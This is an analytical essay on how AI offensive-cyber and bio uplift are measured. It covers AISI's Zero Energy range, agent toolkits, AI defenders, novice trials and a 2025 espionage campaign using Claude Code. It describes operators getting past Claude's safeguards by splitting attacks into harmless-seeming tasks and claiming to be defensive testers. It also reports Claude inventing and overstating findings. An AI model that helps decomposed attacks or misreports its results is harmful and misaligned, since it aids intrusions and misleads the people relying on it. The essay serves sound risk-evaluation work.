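AISI took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy range, and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run the first time AISI used the range.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path by themselves in a network where nobody has deliberately left one.

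### The test and its results

The network has three separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on individual machines and a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts. Each model started on a Linux machine connected to the range, without login details for the range. The model had to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering the hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective.

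| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. News reports such as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) focused on that run, but the typical run took almost three times as long.

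AISI describes the routes only in general terms. The models attacked well-protected services by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. They used knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, and combined what they learned from different machines. AISI had not seen this kind of research in its earlier ranges.

A range with a planned route gives a model less reason to do such research. In The Last Ones, the designers made sure that certain techniques would work, so a model could get a long way by recognising where to use them and applying them in the right order. In Zero Energy, a model first had to discover which attacks were possible. The designers didn't know either, so its success didn't depend on their having thought of the route.

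One of the two ways to reach OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold requires this kind of success. The model has to carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. Scores for a list of stages could hardly show this ability, because whoever wrote the list would already have supplied the strategy. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical.

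### Scoring without a list of steps

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 78%. By the chain rule, the conditional success rate at any stage that every route must pass through must be at least as high as the rate for the whole attack. The model must therefore have been good at all such stages under the test conditions, even though nobody listed them.

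GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much less informative, because it may have made no progress or stopped just before the end. On The Last Ones, AISI could compare models that never finished by counting the steps they completed. Zero Energy has no list of steps, so an evaluator who wants to know why a model failed has to work through the records of very long runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, for instance, used 73.1 million tokens. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

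Evaluators could partly fix this by scoring what the agent controls, such as the number of accounts or machines, instead of the steps it has taken. That would work for any route, but an agent with one useful password may be closer to the goal than one that controls ten unimportant machines. The success rate also doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, since both always succeeded. They differ in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra needing little more than a third of GPT-6 Astra's time.

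Tests of single skills had shown a much smaller difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% both on attacking simulated networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 85%. Small differences can grow over a long attack. If a takeover required ten independent successes of each kind, those scores would give GPT-5.6 Sol an 11% chance and GPT-6 Astra a 100% chance. But making that calculation in advance would have required knowing how many successes the attack needed, and the single tasks may not have tested the kind of research that AISI observed.

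Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This is consistent with AISI's result, because "hardened" covers a wide range of protection and Zero Energy had some gaps. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which protects login secrets, because they worked badly on the simulated machines. The systems also lacked security updates released from September onwards.

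### The untested way in

One of the gaps was an accident. The designers had not planned a route through the network, but they had assumed that an attacker would have to take over one of its outward-facing machines before reaching the protected systems inside. A mistake in the router's settings let the models skip that stage by disguising their traffic as coming from inside the network.

Real networks contain such mistakes too, and the models needed some skill to exploit this one. AISI nevertheless treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often the models could get into a correctly configured version of the network from outside. If GPT-6.2 Astra got in on one attempt out of ten and always succeeded afterwards, its success rate for the whole attack would be 10%.

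Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that in the next version of the range, AISI plans to run one test in which the model begins outside the network and another in which it already has a foothold there. This is a limited return to decomposition, because it splits the attack only at the point where the intruder gets in and leaves the model to find its own route on either side.

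Running both tests could also let evaluators compare isolated and conditional success rates, which most decomposed tests don't allow. The test that starts from a prepared foothold gives an isolated score for everything after entry, and the runs that get in from outside give a conditional rate for the same work. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs from the prepared foothold but in only 60% of those where it made its own. Either its own footholds must be less useful than the tester's, or getting in must have used up time and tokens that it needed later. If the two rates are similar, evaluators would have some reason to trust isolated scores for attacks of this kind.

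AISI ran all these tests without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in public versions. That was the right choice for measuring what the models can do, but the results don't show what an ordinary user could get them to do. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

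### Five steps through AISI's own cloud

Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and lacks the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. AISI has separately tested models on a real cloud system, its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's servers. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks using AI agents to attack a staging copy of the platform, a separate version for trying out changes. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to gain extra permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal login credentials.

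A mistake in how the platform kept its users apart let an ordinary user get into other people's work and data in five steps, without the victims doing anything. One model found this attack for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Part of the exercise resembled reviewing each setting separately. Staff asked models to read the platform's source code and report any weaknesses. This produced more "high" and "critical" warnings than any other method, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than their ratings. Some described deliberate trade-offs, and others described attacks that a protection elsewhere in the code already prevented. This method was the easiest to set up, but it required the most human time because sorting the warnings took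 so long.

AISI credits two other methods with finding the five-step attack. In one, an agent explored the running system on its own. In the other, a security researcher steered a model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand. Both methods made it possible to try a step, see what access it gave and choose the next step accordingly.

A reviewer checking each setting separately might still have noticed the faulty one. AISI doesn't list the five steps, so outsiders can't tell how harmless each one looked. But a setting's danger depends on what an attacker can reach before and after using it. Checking combinations by hand quickly becomes impossible, because a system with 50 minor weaknesses has more than two million possible sets of five.

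AISI calls the five steps independent, meaning that they use separate techniques. They are not statistically independent, and multiplying their success rates would describe the attack badly. For example, five steps at 80% each would give a 33% chance of success. But a setting in a cloud system usually either allows a step or doesn't, so an attack that has worked once will probably work again until someone changes the settings. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the attacker finds the route. AISI doesn't say how many attempts failed to find it, so £150 is the price of one success and doesn't show how often a model would succeed.

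The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring, which was the same as on the real platform. A basic commercial alert system flagged nothing the autonomous agents did. A more advanced system detected some of their more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. AISI doesn't report whether anyone could have acted on those alerts in time to stop the attack.

### What a live defender changes

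Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to investigate alerts and respond. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) measured the effect of adding AI defenders to simulated networks. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had up to 60 minutes, and its score was the number of flags (hidden strings of text) it captured. The table shows the results when Opus 4.6 was also the defender.

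| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The researchers placed the single defender where they expected it to block an important path. On the small network, it secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker got in through a second server with the same flaw. The large network had ten such servers, so protecting one made little difference. In another trial, the defender guarded a database that the attacker never reached even with no defence. Blocking one stage stops an attack only if every route goes through the blocked point.

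The study's measure of defensive success partly hides this because it counts every flag the attacker failed to capture, including the ten it missed on the large network even with no defender present. The defender guarding the database that the attacker never reached therefore gets a success rate of 33%, although it changed nothing.

Defending every machine worked completely, and cost less than $3 when one agent controlled the whole network. But the defenders had the advantage of administrator access and already knew the layout, which the attacker had to discover. They also protected the machines largely by blocking network traffic, so much that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe every server on the large network as unreachable. A real company can't do that for long, because its staff and customers need the servers. The study measured flags and captured machines, so defenders weren't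 marked down for shutting out legitimate users.

The researchers also used two more realistic exercises from a company that trains military and government teams, and gave the defender a 30-minute head start. In a military intelligence exercise, Opus 4.6 took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when another copy of it defended the network. In an exercise based on a company network, the defender slowed the attack to a third of its undefended speed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%.

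A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker in the company exercise ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did. It then failed to change the passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defence. Detecting an intruder and stopping one are separate stages of defence, and a good score on detection doesn't guarantee that a model can stop the attacker.

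Human defenders also vary widely. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on practice attacks by the US government's cybersecurity agency against two critical infrastructure organisations. The testers gained domain-wide control in both, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

An active defender's effect on the Zero Energy results would therefore have depended on how quickly it shut the intruder out. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of detecting and shutting out an intruder. A run of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length would then have about a 20% chance of finishing, and a run of GPT-6 Astra's median length about 1%. For a much slower team, with a 50% chance of shutting the intruder out within 10 days, the same calculation gives 96% and 88%. Two models with identical scores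 on an undefended range could thus perform very differently against a fast team but almost equally against a slow one.

The calculation also assumes that both models are equally easy to detect. An attacker that leaves fewer traces would have more time, but there is little sign that the newer models are better at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests of this skill, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

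## When a tool or a person supplies the missing step

Most evaluations, including AISI's test of the Astra models, leave out human help, but real attackers have no reason to do without it. If a model is bad at one stage, they can add software for that stage, do it themselves or pass it to a different model.

### Incalmo

In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. The largest is a replica of the network at Equifax, the US credit-reporting company that suffered a data breach in 2017. There, the attacker has to break into a web server, find login details on it and use them to copy files from 48 databases. Another imitates the network of the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and includes machines that control physical equipment.

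No model completed an attack when given a command line and a standard set of hacking programs. The best result came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which copied one of 25 files from one network in a single run. The researchers also tested PentestGPT, a tool that advises human testers, by having a person type in its commands without adding any ideas. The person reached no goal on any network.

To find out why, the researchers drew each network as an attack graph, a map of everything an attacker can achieve and the actions that lead from one achievement to the next. They then sorted the models' commands on two of the networks. Depending on the model and network, 28% to 81% were irrelevant, such as attempts to guess passwords where guessing could not work. Another 9% to 32% had a useful aim but contained mistakes. For example, models scanned for flaws with the wrong settings, so the scans found none.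 Of the 235 relevant, correct commands, 229 only located machines.

Incalmo, the toolkit that Singer and colleagues built in response, sits between the model and the network. The model chooses among five kinds of task (scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine, copy data out) instead of writing commands itself, and a component called the action planner carries out the task with the right commands. A second component records what the attack has found so far, and a third uses that record to work out possible routes. On the Equifax replica, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the toolkit to run a scan, infect a web server and search it, and then used the login details found there to take the files from all 48 databases.

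The researchers tested six models with Incalmo, giving each five runs of up to 75 minutes per network. They also removed parts of the toolkit to see which mattered.

| What the models had | Best result across all models and runs |
|---|---|
| Command line only | One file on one network |
| Incalmo without the action planner | No goal reached on any network |
| Incalmo without direct access to the record and routes | Some partial and complete successes, on fewer networks |
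| All of Incalmo | Complete success on 5 networks, partial on 4 more |

In the version shown in the second row, the models could still use 19 ready-made low-level actions, including a working exploit for a flaw in the web server software. They failed because they could not assemble small actions into a task that worked, not because they lacked exploits. An evaluator who had tested exploit writing separately might have found a real weakness there and mistaken it for the bottleneck.

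The score of nearly zero for moving between machines therefore applied to a model with a command line, and the same model could do it with different software. The software even mattered more than the size of the model, since the small Claude 3.5 Haiku used Incalmo to copy all 25 files from the network where the larger Sonnet had copied one without it. The first set of results did not show that these models would be unable to help an attacker who had such a toolkit.

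The researchers gave the models a good deal of help. Anthropic, which took part in the research, acknowledges that the team built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind and that the networks had no active defences. Incalmo contained only five exploits, so an attacker on a real network would probably have to add others. Results also varied between runs. The headline results count the best of five runs, and the only case of complete success in all five was Haiku on the Colonial Pipeline imitation.

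The one network where every model failed required a second scan from inside. The Incalmo toolkit could have carried out that scan, but even the best models failed to complete it and pursued other targets. The toolkit removed one bottleneck but exposed another in planning, which it still left to the model.

*AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, a TechInformed article, summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026, which attributed the failure of long attacks partly to irrelevant commands and to agents losing track of what they had done. Incalmo had offered a remedy for both problems a year earlier. Newer models need that remedy less. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took all the data from the Equifax replica in two of five runs with only a command line, but without the toolkit it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks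 tested. The Astra models have since gone much further on Zero Energy.

Booz Allen, a US consultancy that sells cyber services, concludes in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models in isolation understates the risk, and that evaluations should measure the model together with its harness, tools and autonomy. Incalmo supports this conclusion. But a test of the whole system covers only the tools the tester chose, and someone may publish a better tool soon afterwards.

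### Novices with a chatbot, then with an agent

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), from the US research institute RAND, studied people as well as models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three complete attack chains. Half could consult AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the control group could not. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in security.

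AI access made little measurable difference to whether people finished a chain. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without it. AI access raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but the estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started, through basic skills or motivation, rather than a boost to every stage. Refusals also affected half of those with AI access and slowed them down.

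RAND then gave the same challenges to an AI agent, as reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The agent was Claude Code, a program that lets Claude run commands on a computer, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas people in the earlier trial had been given eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process froze.

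The human participants may have limited the results of the first trial, because they had to turn a chatbot's advice into a working attack, whereas the agent did that part too. But RAND changed both the models and the way they were used, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much each change contributed. The second study also recruited no novices. Its conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same is an inference from how little the researchers had to contribute, and it applies to challenges with no defenders.

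A real case makes the inference more believable. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, OALABS analysts recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server an attacker had used. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude found exposed services, identified possible flaws and wrote the exploits. But the agents did not make up for every weakness. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the attacker left serious gaps in their own work.

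Sperisen and colleagues also saw one AI model use progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. This is a reason for evaluators to reset the test environment between models, since the second model's score otherwise includes some of the first one's work. Similarly, if a company doesn't fully clean up after a break-in, a weaker attacker may be able to continue from where a stronger one stopped.

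Models with different weaknesses can also complement each other. Suppose an attack has two stages, and one model succeeds at the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, while another model has the opposite success rates. Working alone, each would complete the attack in 9% of attempts. If each does the stage it is good at, and the handover always works, together they would complete it in 81% of attempts, which an evaluation of either model alone would not show.

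### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of people supplying the missing steps. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

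| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and persuaded Claude to take part |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and services, often for several targets at once | Gave overall direction |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws, wrote and tested exploits, and used them after approval | Approved the attack |
| Stealing login details and moving through the network | Collected login details and tested where they worked | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
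| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to copy out |
| Documentation | Kept detailed records throughout | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It based the estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests. Because Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, it may have missed human work done elsewhere, such as building the software that coordinated the attack.

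Anthropic also gives times for two examples. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the combined time was therefore between about 1% and 14%.

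A small share of the work can still be essential. The operators may have kept the approvals for themselves because they wanted control, in which case Claude could perhaps have continued without approval. But they had to check all of its results, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented it. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

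A model's false reports are a much smaller obstacle when a person is there to check them. Suppose only one in five of the passwords that a model reports is real, and testing each takes two minutes. The operator finds a working password every ten minutes on average. In an end-to-end test without a person, the same false reports might ruin most runs.

People also help by choosing a direction. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that agents were generally very good at tasks when told what to attack, but less effective in a more realistic setting with less direction. The Israeli news outlet Calcalist reports the same pattern, saying that success rates fell sharply and the cost per breach was two to two-and-a-half times higher. The agents spread their efforts over many routes or kept repeating one that had failed. A human researcher usually recognises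 a dead end fairly quickly, so a few minutes of the researcher's attention can save an agent hours.

The group filled other gaps with ready-made tools, overwhelmingly open-source programs for scanning networks, cracking passwords and attacking databases. Most of its own development went into connecting these tools to Claude. Google DeepMind's experts had found weaponisation to be the most resource-intensive stage of major attacks, but this campaign needed little custom malware.

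The operators themselves used decomposition to get past Claude's safeguards. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and they told Claude that they worked for security firms carrying out defensive tests. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studies the same tactic, using eight tasks for novice attackers to test whether models help with a harmful goal when the requests arrive as harmless steps. Checking each request on its own can miss an attack, as can scoring each stage separately, because the danger lies in how the parts combine.

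### When a missing stage is reassuring

A model's failure at one stage is reassuring only if no available person, tool or other model can perform that stage instead. An evaluator who multiplies stage scores therefore has to use the success rate of whoever or whatever would perform each stage, and include the chance that each handover works. A competent attacker will choose the combination of people, tools and models with the largest product, but an evaluator who tests one model alone has calculated the product for only one combination.

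The main objection is that handovers fail. An operator may misread a model's report, or a model may fail to account for what the operator has changed. In the earlier eight-stage example, a person who took over the weak stage raised the chance of success from 0.035 to 0.63. If the handovers to and from that person each work 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.51, still about 15 times the original. Each would have to fail more than three-quarters of the time to cancel the benefit.

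When the model already does a stage fairly well, the same handovers make help counterproductive. If the model succeeds 80% of the time and a person succeeds 95% of the time, handing the stage over and back lowers the rate to 77%. Help is therefore most valuable at the stages with the lowest scores, which are the stages most likely to reassure an evaluator. Good records also reduce the losses from handovers. In the espionage campaign, Claude's own notes let one operator take over from another.

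Some stages also take a lot of work to fill. An attacker who needs two weeks of an expert's time for every target can attack about 26 a year. If each target instead needs half an hour of checking, roughly the upper end of Anthropic's two examples combined, one operator could handle 16 in an eight-hour day. The first attacker may still be dangerous to a few valuable targets, but cannot run a mass campaign. Someone has to build a toolkit only once, and others can then copy it. A stage that needs new expert work for each target is therefore a more durable barrier than one that needs good software. Practical laboratory skill, which matters for biological weapons, is even harder to copy.

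The person available to supply the missing step may not be skilled enough either. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, of which 120 used AI agents. Elite teams' output rose by as much as 4.1 times, but less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* adds that junior staff with AI can produce more without learning to check the results or direct agents on harder problems. Teams were not randomly assigned AI agents, so other differences between them may explain part of the contest results.

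These results are consistent with RAND's if the person's skill matters more on harder tasks. Claude Code needed almost no help with RAND's challenges, so a novice would have had little to get wrong. When the agent makes a mistake, someone has to notice, and a novice often can't. A stage where the agent is weak may therefore protect a target from beginners but do little to stop a group like the one Anthropic found.

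An attacker can also lose a helper. Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them over ten days, which removed Claude from every stage at once. A ban blocks the attacker, as a defender does in Lockheed Martin's kill chain, but it works only while the attacker has no adequate substitute. An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever its developer does.

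## Testing help with biological weapons stage by stage

AISI can let a model attack a whole company network because the network is simulated. An end-to-end test for biological weapons would require someone to make a dangerous pathogen and release it, so evaluators have to test the stages separately. They ask models questions, have people write plans with a model's help, and watch beginners do laboratory work with harmless materials. They can never check their combined estimate against the real outcome, the way Palisade did by counting full runs.

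### What companies test

Companies describe these tests in system cards, which they publish when they release a model. OpenAI's cards have divided the work into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists separate tests of weapons knowledge, long virology tasks and computational biology. It also lists a trial of help with acquiring a weapon and sessions in which experts probed the model. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to require ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them.

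Each test is deliberately narrow. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a speaker from SecureBio, which builds such tests, explained that a single test should measure one specific capability. This makes scores easy to interpret, but, as with CTFs, they don't show whether one person could use all the tested capabilities in turn.

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes the dispute over models that score in the top 1% on Biology Olympiad questions. Some people think such scores suggest that models could soon teach terrorists. Sceptics reply that the models only repeat what anyone could have found with a search engine.

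Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the companies' tests for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that models quickly reach top scores on the published question sets, and that it is unclear what a top score implies about real risk. They rated the Virology Capabilities Test well above some other sets because it targets practical knowledge that virologists usually pick up in the laboratory. But they concluded that existing tests do not fully resolve the strongest doubts about whether language models add to the danger.

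### The dispute over laboratory skill

Much of that doubt rests on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and cannot easily put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If biological weapons require a lot of it, a model that only produces text can't supply it, and laboratory work remains a bottleneck however much the model improves at everything else.

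In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this reasoning creates a false sense of security, and that safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge and use inadequate benchmarks. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also cite past efforts to document laboratory procedures for viruses, because a skill that someone can write down is less tacit than people assumed, and a model can pass it on.

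The bomber shows that the need for practical skill does not always stop a determined person. He is weaker evidence of how often such people succeed, because those who tried and failed are less likely to appear in the record, and because his work was chemistry, which does not involve keeping living cells healthy. A reader may also follow every step of a written procedure and still get a poor result. The two sides disagree about how often an untrained person with good instructions succeeds in the lab, which can be measured.

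The Virology Capabilities Test can't settle that, because no novice has to act on the answers. It can show that a model can put practical knowledge into words, which supports Brent and McKelvey. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also named tacit knowledge as one reason rigorous measurement is so hard in biology. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* agrees with critics that uplift studies in real laboratories would be the strongest evidence, but argues that tests of models still have an important place below them in the hierarchy. One advantage of these tests is that a company can run them quickly on a new model before release.

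### Trials of written plans

Some trials fall between question tests and laboratory work. In these, people write a plan and experts grade it. RAND (2024) ran an early one and concluded that language models did not substantially increase the risk from planning a biological attack. It also recommended making any future trial more sensitive by testing more models with more researchers.

Anthropic's trial for Opus 4 measured help with acquiring and planning a weapon. According to *AI and biological risk*, an article on the Alignment Forum, Anthropic treated uplift of fivefold or more as a sign of significant risk, and the result was below that threshold. The article says Ho and Berg complain that nobody outside the company can tell where the threshold came from.

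A ratio is also an awkward threshold for a graded plan, because the grade has a maximum. If people without the model average 25%, even perfect plans would score only four times as much, so no model could reach fivefold uplift. If they average 5%, a model that raises the average to 25% reaches the threshold, although most of the plans are still bad. The same model could land above or below the threshold depending on how hard the graders made the exercise.

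The difference between the groups also indicates how much safeguards on the model could help. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* considers the case where people do well both with and without AI. That would suggest the danger is high, but such safeguards would do little to reduce it.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, without the safety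 filters that might have blocked some answers.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless or low-risk, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate so that completing them all would not produce anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions or technical training. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The researchers blocked email and chat, so nobody could ask an expert. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

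Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. The table gives the results for each task. Its counts for cell culture and the core tasks come from the published group percentages, and the others are calculated from the differences and ratios the researchers reported.

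| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
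| All three core tasks | 5 (7%) | 4 (5%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value that means no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear benefit. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at it, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). However, the researchers tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the higher chance of a false positive. A common adjustment would have required a P value below 0.0125.

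People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Scientists traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor, but more than half of the people without AI managed it too. Hong and colleagues think the success of the group without AI challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge makes cell culture hard for novices, so it also gives Brent and McKelvey some support.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them, all but the final step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps are in sequence. If more people in one group start a task, that group is likely to lead at many of the later steps too. The researchers allowed for this with a statistical model that compared how far each person got. It estimated the probability that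 AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

### The same people succeeded at several tasks

The trial also provides a rare check on multiplying stage scores in biology. If success at the three core tasks were independent, the rates in the table would predict that one participant in the internet group and one or two in the AI group would complete all three. Across both groups, nine did, nearly four times the prediction.

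This is partly because participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. Skill also seems to carry over between tasks. Five of the nine people in the internet group who produced the virus also succeeded at cloning, compared with 18% of the whole group. An evaluator who multiplied the separate rates would have badly underestimated how often a capable novice completes all three tasks.

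Even so, completing all three tasks was easier than carrying out a real project from start to finish. The researchers supplied the DNA for virus production, so participants who had failed at cloning could still attempt it. They also provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and simplified some tasks. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the successful participants could have set up a laboratory or completed the whole process alone.

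### What the trial could and could not detect

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial assuming that 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. A companion study surveyed experts and experienced forecasters, who predicted 12% and 27%. All these figures were far too high, mainly because cloning and virus production proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 59% of people without AI would succeed at cloning, but only 18% did.

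With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The confidence interval is also wide, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times as high.

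After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best single estimate from the trial. For novices using the models of that summer, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

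A 1.4-fold improvement at each of five independent stages would compound to more than fivefold. But the pooled model's estimate for the three core tasks combined is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial shows no sign of such compounding. When the same few people succeed at every task, help with the easier tasks barely changes how many people complete them all.

### Why a better plan may not lead to success

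A large uplift in planning can lead to only a small increase in final successes. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 people produce a workable plan without a model, and 5 of those 20 succeed in the laboratory. With the model, 60 of the 100 produce a workable plan. If a quarter of them succeeded as before, the total would be 15. But the extra 40 could not write a plan without help, and they may well be less able in the laboratory too. If the original 5 still succeed and only one of the extra 40 does, the total is 6, so the model has tripled the number of workable plans but raised the number of final successes by a fifth.

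Hong and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Experts write the questions in most benchmarks, using technical terms. Novices, unlike experts, often can't recognise a wrong answer or ask a better question. In the cloning task, the models frequently gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but were no quicker to submit a correct one.

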